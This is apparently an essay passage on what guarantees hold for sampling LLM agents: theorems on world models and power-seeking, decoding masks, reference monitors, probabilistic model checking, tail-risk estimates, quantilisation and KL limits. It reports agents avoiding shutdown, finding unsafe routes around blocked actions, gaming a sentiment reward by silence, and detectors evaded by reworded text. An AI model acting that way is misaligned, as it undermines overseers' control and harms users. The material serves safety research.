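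Suppose an observer wants to know how often the order database returns an answer. The observer gives the support agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press A and then get at most k answers in ten lookups, or press B and then get more than k. The buttons only record which option the agent is attempting.

If the database answers 90 percent of the time, the chance of at most eight answers is 0.26 and the chance of at most nine is 0.65. An optimal agent therefore presses B for every k up to 8 and A from k = 9. The agent switches at the median number of answers, so the observer can infer, without watching any lookups, that the database answers about 90 percent of the time.

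An agent with a shortfall may switch too early or too late, but only within limits. If δ = 0.2, it can press A only when A's chance of success is at least 80 percent of B's. For a true probability P and an estimate P̂, Richens and colleagues derive the bound

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the depth of the goals, meaning the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in a row. A goal with N lookups has depth 2N + 1, because each lookup counts as two sub-goals (making it and getting the required result) and the button press adds one. For any δ below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as n grows.

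Richens and colleagues prove that when goals concern only the next step, even an optimal agent's choices put no useful limit on the probabilities. An agent can pick the action most likely to work without knowing how likely it is to work.

The theorem avoids the triviality that affects attributed utility functions because it assumes success in the real environment. It takes the goal as given and recovers facts about the world, so an observer can't use it to learn what the agent wants. It also doesn't show that the agent uses its knowledge to plan.

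### An agent that tosses a coin

Determinism matters when the agent presses a button, because a deterministic agent commits to A or B, and the shortfall condition then limits how bad that choice can be. A sampling agent can instead press each button some of the time.

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, whatever k is, and then makes its ten lookups. Exactly one of the goal's two parts will fit the result, so the agent succeeds half the time. The best possible success rate is at most 1, so the agent always achieves at least half of it. But it would choose between the buttons in the same way if the database always answered or never did.

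With a fixed seed, the coin-tosser is deterministic but still uninformative. For some low values of k the seeded agent will press A, even though the database is very unlikely to answer that rarely. Its shortfall on those goals is close to 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that sampling agents also reveal their surroundings if δ is below 1/2. The estimate comes from the value of k at which A becomes the more probable press. For N lookups, the bound is

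|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L / (3N) + 1/N, with L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

As δ approaches 1/2, L grows without limit. Cifuentes attributes the condition to either-or goals, so a proof with other goals might not need it.

The table compares the two bounds for P = 0.5 and goals of depth 201, which means 100 lookups.

| Shortfall δ | Deterministic agent | Sampling agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.056 | 0.087 |
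| 0.49 | 0.070 | 0.176 |
| 0.9 | 0.158 | No bound |

A deterministic agent that reaches only a tenth of the best success rate therefore has a tighter bound than a sampling agent that reaches 51 percent of it. This is because a deterministic agent can't randomise between the two buttons, so it is much harder for it to meet the condition without any information. The tighter bound doesn't mean that poor deterministic agents are better informed.

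At δ = 0.2, most of the gap between the bounds comes from the inequalities used in the proofs. Suppose a sampling agent presses buttons A and B equally often, and let M be the best possible success rate. Pressing B succeeds at a rate of at most M, so pressing A must succeed at a rate of at least (1 − 2δ)M for the average to reach (1 − δ)M. If the agent presses A more often than B, the minimum success rate for A is higher. An agent that always presses the likelier button and then continues as before therefore has a shortfall of at most 2δ. Using 0.4 instead of 0.2 in the deterministic bound gives an error of 0.065, compared with Cifuentes's 0.087. The argument also explains the limit of 1/2, because at δ = 1/2 the shortfall can reach 1, which allows the agent to fail every time.

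Both bounds are loose. With 100 lookups and δ = 0.2, the binomial probabilities imply that a deterministic agent must switch to A at a k between 49 and 51, and a sampling agent must start to favour A at a k between 48 and 52.

When the agent samples its choices, an observer who can't see its probabilities has to repeat each query to estimate which button it is more likely to press. A moderate number of repetitions is enough, because a wrong estimate does little harm when the two probabilities are nearly equal.

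Another of Cifuentes's results, proved only for deterministic agents, is that goals with just two acceptable sequences, such as a run of r answers or a run of s failures, are enough. The goals above combine far more, since four answers in ten lookups can come in 210 different orders. With only two sequences, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

### Succeeding on average

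These theorems require the agent to do reasonably well on every goal in the test, which few real agents would. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the formal bound placed no limit on the error in the estimates. The estimates were still accurate on average, and their error fell with goal depth at about the predicted rate.

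Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version that needs only a low average shortfall and covers sampling agents. If the two halves of a goal have success rates u and v, and the agent picks the worse half with probability w, then

δ = w × |u − v| / max(u, v)

An agent that picks the worse half in 25% of cases has a shortfall of 0.22 when the rates are 0.9 and 0.1, but only 0.05 when they are 0.55 and 0.45. A low shortfall therefore requires the agent to pick the better half reliably only when the rates are far apart.

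If the condition only has to hold on average, Nayebi's bound on the average error never falls below the average shortfall, however long the goals are. For example, an agent with an average shortfall of 0.2 could toss a coin on the goals about roughly two fifths of the transitions and do perfectly on the rest. Making the agent deterministic wouldn't remove this limit, because a deterministic agent could also neglect some transitions.

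The environments are also simpler than the support agent's. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. An irreversible refund breaks the second assumption. Cifuentes extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, but the optimal agent in that proof presses a button and then acts at random until it has made all the required attempts. This works because the goals have no deadline, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. Nayebi instead asks the agent to bet on what it will observe. A single bet shows only which outcome the agent thinks is more likely, but a series of bets against lotteries with known odds shows roughly how likely the agent thinks an outcome is.

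### Why most goals favour staying alive

The theorems about power-seeking instead start from an agent that pursues some goal, and they concern what it will probably do when nobody knows the goal.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the power of a state as roughly how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose the reward for each possible ending is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one ending gets 1/2 on average, one that can choose the better of two gets 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three gets 3/4.

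Turner and colleagues prove that when an environment has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Many environments in which somebody can shut the agent down have these symmetries. They consider only deterministic policies, but this doesn't weaken the result, because a stochastic policy never does better than the best deterministic one.

"Most" refers to a count of reward functions, not to the ones developers are likely to use. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* also describes an environment in which the action that leads to more power (3/4 compared with 2/3) is less likely to be optimal.

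### Agents that choose endings at random

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the agent doesn't have to be optimal. In its main example, Pac-Man can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. Death is the best ending in two of them, and a fruit is best in the other four.

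The same count works for an agent that picks an ending by a softmax over utilities. The table shows its probability of survival.

| Utility of death | Optimal | T = 1 | T = 10 | Uniformly random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Every column averages two thirds. Raising the temperature makes the agent's goal matter less, but it doesn't make survival less common across goals. An agent that always picks the worst ending also survives under four of the six orders, so the tendency to survive doesn't depend on being good at pursuing goals.

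Swapping the utilities of two endings can redirect the choice of any of these agents, a property Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. If, for every goal that leads an agent to one set of endings, n rearranged versions of that goal lead it to a larger set, then at least n times as many goals favour the larger set. For choices among endings, n is the same under softmax as under optimal choice. The only difference is that under softmax, "favour" means the agent is more likely to reach the larger set, rather than certain to.

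But choosing each step at random is different from choosing an outcome at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. A language model samples tokens, so it could behave like either driver. Suppose Pac-Man must make ten correct turns in a row to escape. An agent that chooses between two directions at random each time escapes about once in 1,000 games. One that turns correctly 99 percent of the time escapes in about 90 percent of games.

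It also matters what the agent's utilities are about. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible moves. Suppose only climbing down the ladder avoids death. If the agent cares about where it ends up, most reward functions favour climbing down. If it picks the move with the highest immediate reward, most reward functions favour one of the four moves that lead to death.

Competence therefore still matters, as the ability to bring about the chosen ending. The learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere can't redirect it to them. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be easier to redirect and will therefore show stronger tendencies.

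### Doubts about optimal policies

Turner now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI alignment. One reason is that training uses reward to adjust a network, which doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. Another, raised by a critic, is that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need unlimited computation, so it has little in common with skill. Turner at first defended optimal policies as a useful simplification, but later called that a serious error. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan towards their own goals.

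The philosopher David Thorstad also argues, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a claim strong enough to show that power-seeking AI is an existential risk. In the Pac-Man example, avoiding a ghost keeps two endings open, which is very different from taking power from people.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a more limited claim. It finds "something importantly right" in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but argues that the idea predicts behaviour better if agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar that an agent that has learned one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The paper leaves open whether today's most advanced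 systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

None of these disputes is about sampling. Greedy decoding would satisfy the determinism assumption in Richens and colleagues' theorem, but it wouldn't make the agent succeed at more goals. It can even make an agent succeed at fewer, as shown by the code-search agent that returned far fewer results under greedy decoding. It also wouldn't show whether a trained model pursues the reward it was trained on.

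## Which guarantees about behaviour remain above temperature zero?

Dalrymple and colleagues count a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation as a guarantee, so a policy that samples can have guarantees too. The strictest guarantees hold in every run at any temperature. Others limit how often something happens, or how much harm the agent does on average. The table lists them roughly from strongest to weakest, using the support agent as an example.

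| Guarantee | Example | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No run issues a refund above 99 dollars | Every refund passes through a working mask or check |
| Rarely, by calculation | On this prompt, the agent refuses with probability at most 0.05 | Somebody can read the model's token probabilities |
| Rarely, by testing | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations break the refund rules, with 95 percent confidence | Future conversations resemble the tested ones |
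| On average | Hidden costs are at most ten times those of human staff | The agent's behaviour stays within a fixed factor of theirs |

### Outputs that can't occur

A model that samples from the plain softmax can produce any text that its vocabulary can encode, because every token has a positive probability. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely texts less likely, but they all remain possible as long as the temperature is above zero.

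A mask gives chosen tokens probability zero at every positive temperature. The decoder replaces their logits with minus infinity before applying the softmax, and exp(−∞ / T) is 0 for every positive T. The remaining tokens share all the probability. If a developer masks escalation, the support agent at T = 1 looks up the order with probability 0.88 and asks for details with probability 0.12.

Masks can also enforce rules about longer stretches of text if the decoder keeps track of what the model has written. To cap refunds at 99 dollars, the decoder can allow at most two digits in the amount field of a refund call, and then only the closing bracket. This works only if the decoder can check at each token whether the text can still satisfy the rule. That is easy for amounts and tool names, but impossible for a rule like "never mislead a customer", because no list of tokens separates misleading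 sentences from honest ones.

Many decoders also drop unlikely tokens, for example all but the 50 most likely. The dropped tokens have probability zero, but which tokens are dropped depends on the preceding text, so a harmful token can still be sampled wherever it ranks among the top 50.

The agent's software can also check an action just before it takes effect. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check, called a reference monitor. When the agent proposes a tool call, the monitor holds it back and computes the state it would lead to. If that state breaks a rule, the monitor discards the call and sends the agent an explanation, so it can try something else. Otherwise the call goes ahead.

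If the rules permit the starting state and the monitor allows only calls that lead to permitted states, then by induction no run reaches a forbidden state. This argument doesn't depend on the model, so it holds at any temperature and for any prompt, even one written by an attacker. It assumes that every action passes through the monitor, that the monitor predicts the effects of calls correctly and that the rules forbid the right things. Greedy decoding doesn't strengthen this guarantee. Without a monitor, a greedy model can still issue a huge refund in response to a prompt nobody has tested.

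An agent can still fail at its task when its forbidden actions are blocked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing rules for agents. In one study, even with 94 percent of unsafe actions blocked, agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers call this the "verifier tax" and warn that the evidence for it comes from a single study. They found no system with formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks.

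The rules may also be wrong, and a monitor would enforce a wrong rule as strictly as a correct one. On one benchmark in the review, language models translated requirements from English into a formal planning language, and only 25 to 34 percent of the translations kept the original meaning.

### Staying close to the greedy text

Without a mask, one can still calculate how unlikely other outputs are. Suppose every other token's logit is at least g below that of the most likely token. The ratio of another token's probability to the top token's is then at most exp(−g / T). The top token's probability is at most 1, and a vocabulary of size V contains V − 1 other tokens, so

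P(any token except the top one) ≤ (V − 1) exp(−g / T)

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a gap of 10, this gives:

| Temperature | Bound for one token | Bound for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5, which says nothing | Says nothing |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 4 in 10 trillion | 2 in 10 billion |

The last column adds up the bounds for 500 steps, assuming a gap of at least 10 at each step. Only the gaps along the greedy text matter, because any run that departs from this text must first do so at some step along it. One greedy run with recorded logits is therefore enough to compute the bound. If a property has been proved for the greedy run, such as that it ends with an order lookup, the probability that a sampled run on the same prompt lacks it is at most the value in the last column.

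The bound is useless at T = 1 because it allows for the worst case, in which all 99,999 other tokens have logits exactly 10 below the top one. In practice most logits are much lower, and anyone who has all of them can add up the actual probabilities instead. The formula is more useful when someone can prove a minimum gap for many prompts at once without computing every logit.

This method fails if there is a single near-tie. If the token for granting a refund scores only 0.04 higher than the token for refusing it, the model refuses in about 46 percent of runs even at T = 0.25. Reducing that rate to below 0.1 percent would require a temperature under 0.006. Near-ties are common in ordinary text, as with "Queens, New York" and "New York City" in the answers about Richard Feynman. Most are as harmless as that one, but the bound counts any departure from the greedy text as a failure, even if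 the meaning is the same.

### Following the branches

Calculating where the other branches lead is more informative. A language model that samples its text is a Markov chain whose states are the texts written so far and whose transition probabilities are the token probabilities. Model checkers such as Storm, which can verify a deterministic policy in a random environment, can also analyse this chain. But the number of possible texts is multiplied by the vocabulary size at every step, so any practical method has to leave most of them out.

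LLMChecker, a tool that Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) present in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, builds a limited tree of texts:

1. It starts from a given text and asks the model for the probabilities of the next token.
2. It keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α or until it has k of them.
3. It sends the leftover probability to an end state that stands for everything it has left out.
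4. It repeats this for each new text until the texts are L tokens longer than the first.
5. A separate program scores each text, for example by counting words for men and women, and Storm computes the probability of reaching a text with a given score.

Gross and colleagues ran all their tests at T = 1. With α = 0.8, k = 15 and L = 5, they had several models continue the sentence "The player won because". Mistral-7B had a 0.037 probability of using language that the scoring program classed as male, and a 0.003 probability of using language it classed as female. Given the opening words of *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a 0.33 probability of closely reproducing the novel, compared with 0.06 for the smaller Gemma-2B.

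These figures are exact for the tree but only lower bounds for the model, because some of the discarded texts may also contain gendered words. A threshold of 0.8 can discard up to 20 percent of the probability at each step, and up to 67 percent over five steps, even when the limit of k tokens removes no further tokens. Even this short tree had about 255,000 states for Mistral, and a single query took more than 13 hours.

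Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, turn the leftover into part of the result. Every path in their tree is a real path of the model with its original probability. The tree can miss outputs with a certain property, but the missed ones can't have more probability than the tree left out. For a property of finished outputs, this gives

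P(found in the tree) ≤ P(true) ≤ P(found in the tree) + P(left out)

Suppose the support agent's tree contains replies that grant a refund with a total probability of 0.62 and replies that refuse it with a total probability of 0.33, with a leftover of 0.05. Then the agent grants the refund with a probability between 0.62 and 0.67. If no reply in the tree insults the customer, the probability that the agent does so is at most 0.05, but it may not be zero.

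Spieker and colleagues applied the method to a small model that plans how to manufacture a part. There are only 7,840 possible part descriptions, and the model's vocabulary has 53 tokens. A plan must begin with one shaping operation, continue with any refinements and end with any finishing operations. The researchers compared versions of the model trained on different shares of the data.

| Share of data used in training | Test accuracy | Probability left out of the tree | Parts certified as correctly ordered with probability 0.9 or more |
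|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 86% | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 16% | 25% |
| 15% | 100% | 9% | 58% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 97% |
| 70% | 100% | 3% | 100% |

The version trained on 15 percent of the data got every test case right under greedy decoding, but it put more than 9 percent of its probability on outputs that greedy decoding never selects, which aren't necessarily wrong. For versions trained on at least 10 percent of the data, the tree contained no badly ordered plans, so the low figures in the last column come from the probability in branches the method hadn't followed. For the 15 percent version, that probability was too high for the method to certify 42 percent of the parts.

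For the versions trained on 30 and 70 percent of the data, at least 97 percent of parts kept their certificate at every temperature tested up to 1. The share fell sharply at 1.3, as more probability moved to tokens below the method's 0.5 percent cut-off. A part can therefore lose its certificate before its behaviour gets worse.

Sampling can also improve results that software can check. Greedy decoding produces only one output to check, but if one sample passes with probability p, at least one of ten independent samples passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. For the version trained on 1 percent of the data, Spieker and colleagues calculated that ten samples at T = 0.5 would include a correctly ordered plan for practically every part.

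The method takes a lot of computation for larger models. The second system tested, which writes chemical formulas, has a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. Its trees had 13,000 states on average and took about eight minutes each to build, although the outputs were at most 20 tokens long. An agent's output is often hundreds of tokens long. If a tree discards 1 percent of the remaining probability at each step, it has lost 63 percent after 100 steps, and the interval is too wide to be very useful.

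### Bounds from test runs

Testing works for long outputs and requires no access to the model's internals. If an agent fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 3,000 and p = 0.001, this is 5 percent. So 3,000 runs without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.001. A bound of one in a million would take about three million such runs.

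The Clopper–Pearson method can bound the failure rate even when a few runs fail. It finds the highest rate that is still compatible with the results. One failure in 3,000 runs gives an upper bound of about 0.0016, and three failures give about 0.0026. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use this method for the tools that agents rely on.

Such a bound applies only to the temperature and mix of inputs used in the test. In Libert and colleagues' trading scenario, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law far more often at temperature 0.6 than at 0, so a bound measured at one setting is little evidence about the other. The bound is also an average over inputs. If 3,000 randomly chosen customers each have one clean conversation, there may still be one customer in 2,000 with whom the agent fails every time. A sampling agent could instead have the same small chance of failing with every customer, and the test results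 wouldn't distinguish these cases.

Conformal prediction, another method based on tests, gives guarantees about new inputs. A developer might record, for each of 999 past disputes, how many samples the agent needed before it produced an acceptable settlement. Suppose the 950th smallest of these numbers is 8. If the next dispute comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Eight samples will therefore include an acceptable settlement with a probability of at least 95 percent. Like the bound from clean runs, this guarantee is an average over disputes, and it fails if customers start complaining about different things. Spieker and colleagues point out that conformal methods treat the model as a black box, whereas their own method uses the model's token probabilities.

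### Failures too rare for ordinary tests

Testing one greedy answer per prompt can miss much of the harmful behaviour that appears when the same model samples its answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 samples per request at T = 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 18 percent.

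Another model judged which answers were harmful, and over so many samples its mistakes could add up. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of completely safe requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests such mistakes are rarer than that, at least for Olmo's answers.

Drawing 10,000 samples for every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sample from this version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

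Suppose the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.2 and the original model gives it with probability 0.00002. Each time the answer appears, it counts as 0.0001 of a failure. In 500 samples it appears about 100 times, for a total of 0.01, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 0.00002. Sampling the original model 500 times would have only a 1 percent chance of producing this answer.

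In the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. It produces an estimate, not a certified bound, and it requires access to the model's weights.

These estimates also show that the rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful answers from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent. A bound for the original wording would have been correct, but it would not have applied to a customer who happened to use the reworded version.

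Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to try to predict how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment is to produce an unwanted behaviour. They measure this probability, p, for each test prompt and look at how the highest p grows with the number of prompts. In their data, −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

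Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in prompts has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its size. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the forecast exponent is about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts (p = 0.002) and about 1.8 for 100,000 (p = 0.017). A test with 1,000 prompts and one answer each would almost certainly have found no instance of the behaviour.

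When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were too low about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high. To save computation, most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful text instead of any harmful answer. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. The method is useful for deciding where to look for problems, but it can't rule them out.

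### Limits on average cost

Some guarantees limit the average harm an agent does without identifying the harmful actions. Quantilisation, which samples from the top few percent of a reference distribution, provides one. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for agents whose utility function leaves out things people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

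Let D(a) be the probability that a human would choose action a, and let Q be a quantiliser that samples from the top share q of human actions. Restricting the choice to a share q multiplies the probability of the remaining actions by 1/q, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

If human staff cause hidden costs of 2 dollars per dispute on average, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 causes at most 20 dollars per dispute on average. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions cause the costs.

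A deterministic policy can also have a bound of this kind, but the bound is useful only if the policy chooses common actions. If the agent always takes an action that staff choose 40 percent of the time, its expected cost is at most 2.5 times theirs. If it always takes the highest-scoring action and staff choose that action once in a million disputes, the bound is a million times their cost. Sampling lets the quantiliser use rare, high-scoring actions without giving any one of them too much probability.

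The quantiliser's guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how much the utility function can underrate an action (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). Suppose staff choose A and B equally often and the utility function ranks A higher, but it misses 1,000 units of harm from A and 1,000 units of benefit from B. These hidden effects cancel out on average for the staff, while a quantiliser with q = 0.5 always chooses A and so always causes the harm. Carey proves that if hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, either plain imitation or plain optimisation has the better guarantee.

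Carey also tested quantilisers on three simple games with flawed rewards. They beat agents trained to maximise the flawed reward in all three, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only one of the three for which the theory gave a guarantee. The trained networks only approximated true quantilisers, so these results don't contradict the theorem, but they show that a real system may not get the theorem's benefits.

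The bound also weakens quickly if the agent quantilises each step separately. With q = 0.1, one step can be up to ten times as likely as under the human distribution, and a sequence of ten steps up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. The agent has to quantilise over complete plans to give a useful guarantee over a whole conversation.

### Closeness to a trusted model

If a model is trained with a penalty on its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, and that divergence is finite, the trained model is guaranteed not to produce any output that the reference model never produces. Masking an output in the reference model therefore rules it out in the trained model too.

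The guarantee is weak for outputs that are rare but not impossible. Suppose the reference model does something in a fraction b of conversations. A policy that always does it, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has a divergence of ln(1/b) over the whole conversation. A limit of 10 therefore allows a policy to always do something that the reference model does at least once in 22,000 conversations. The limit would have to be about 0.08 to keep a behaviour that the reference model shows once in a million conversations below 1 percent.

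Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that the problem is worse when the reference model only imitates the people we trust. In a new situation, an imitator's predictions of what those people would do are uncertain, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. An agent can therefore stay close to the imitator without staying close to the people. Suppose a human would never delete a customer's account, but the imitator does so in one case in a thousand. An agent that copies the imitator exactly then has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the human.

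Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours simple ones. Once something simple and unprecedented happens, a policy can come close to the highest possible reward while diverging only slightly from this imitator. The divergence depends on the length of the program needed to describe the goal and the event, and more training data barely increases it. No real model is such an imitator, so they also ran an experiment.

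In one experiment, a language model was trained to play a teacher and rewarded when the student's replies had positive sentiment. The untrained version of the same model played the student and served as the reference. When the teacher's total divergence from the reference was limited to 10 or 20 per conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Another model compared the conversations and rated the untrained teacher's as better 85 percent of the time at a limit of 10 and 89 percent at a limit of 20.

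The teacher used much of its allowed divergence from the reference model in the first few replies. After several silences, the reference model also assigned a high probability to silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, the teacher was silent at least as often, although the divergence per token was lower. A low average divergence per token therefore guarantees little about behaviour in a long conversation.

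Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of several plausible theories about the human. The table shows three theories about a member of the support staff.

| Action | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant refund | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Escalate | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
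| Delete account | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 0.8, and it asks a human for help the other 20 percent of the time. As long as the true theory is among those it considers, the imitator never does anything the human would never do, and neither does any agent with finite divergence from the imitator. Nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it.

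### From one step to a long run

A failure rate that sounds low for one step can be high for a whole run. If an agent fails with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

To keep this chance below 1 percent, the rate per step would have to be about 0.00001.

If failures at different steps are not independent, the same failure rate per step can produce very different results. One run in a thousand might fail at every step while the others never fail, or every run might fail exactly once, at an unpredictable step. In general, the chance that a run contains a failure is at most the sum of the chances of failure at each step. Here that sum is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

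Whole runs can depend on each other too. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) considers a refund agent that succeeds in 72 percent of runs. If runs are independent, five in a row succeed with probability 0.72⁵, or about 0.19. But if the agent always succeeds on 72 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest, five runs on one randomly chosen task all succeed with probability 0.72. Shared conditions, such as the difficulty of a task, can only raise the chance that every run succeeds and can only lower the chance that at least one does. In the extreme case, greedy decoding in a fixed environment, every repetition gives the same result, so retrying a failed run never helps.

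The same paper tests whether a Markov chain, the kind of model Nottingham recommends, describes an agent's recorded runs. Its software, TraceToChain, sorts the agent's steps into a few states, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, and counts how often each state follows another. It then runs two checks:

- whether the chain predicts how many steps successful runs take
- whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one would improve the predictions

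In all 15 data sets where the simulated agents' next steps depended on the last two states, the first check missed the problem and the second caught it.

If a chain passes both checks, we can use it to calculate the probability of success within any number of steps. On simulated runs not used to build the chain, the predicted probabilities were off by at most 0.053. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves tests on raw recordings from two widely used agent benchmarks to future work. Even a chain that fits well only estimates the agent's reliability, with a margin of error, so it can't support a claim that something never happens.

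### Monitors that work with probabilities

A monitor can't always tell whether an action breaks a rule. If a rule forbids agents to send confidential data to outsiders, for instance, the monitor may have to rely on a detector that only estimates the probability that a message is confidential. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe an agent about to send out a summary of two messages, whose probabilities of being confidential are 0.45 and 0.25. A monitor that checks each message against a threshold of 0.5 lets both through. But if the two probabilities are independent, the chance that at least one message is confidential is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59.

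Their monitor does not assume that the messages are independent, so the chance that at least one is confidential could be anywhere from 0.45, if the second is confidential only when the first is, to 0.70, if they are never both confidential. The monitor uses the highest possible value and blocks the call if it exceeds the limit. Assuming independence can understate the risk by a much larger factor when several safeguards have to fail together. If two redaction tools each miss a name 1 percent of the time, both miss it in 0.01 percent of cases if their errors are independent, but in up to 1 percent if they tend to miss the same names.

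Computing the exact worst case takes too long during a run because the calculation grows exponentially with the number of uncertain facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore solve a simpler problem that considers only how pairs of facts vary together. Its answer can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it, so the monitor may block some harmless calls. In tests with agents that use terminals and other tools, the monitor balanced security and usefulness better than earlier methods.

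This bound doesn't depend on the agent's temperature, because the monitor evaluates the calls the agent actually makes. The probabilities come from the detectors and other tools, whose failure rates someone has to measure on test data. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker may know these rates but can't change them. If an attacker learns to word a document so that the detector misses it, the measured rate and the bound no longer apply.
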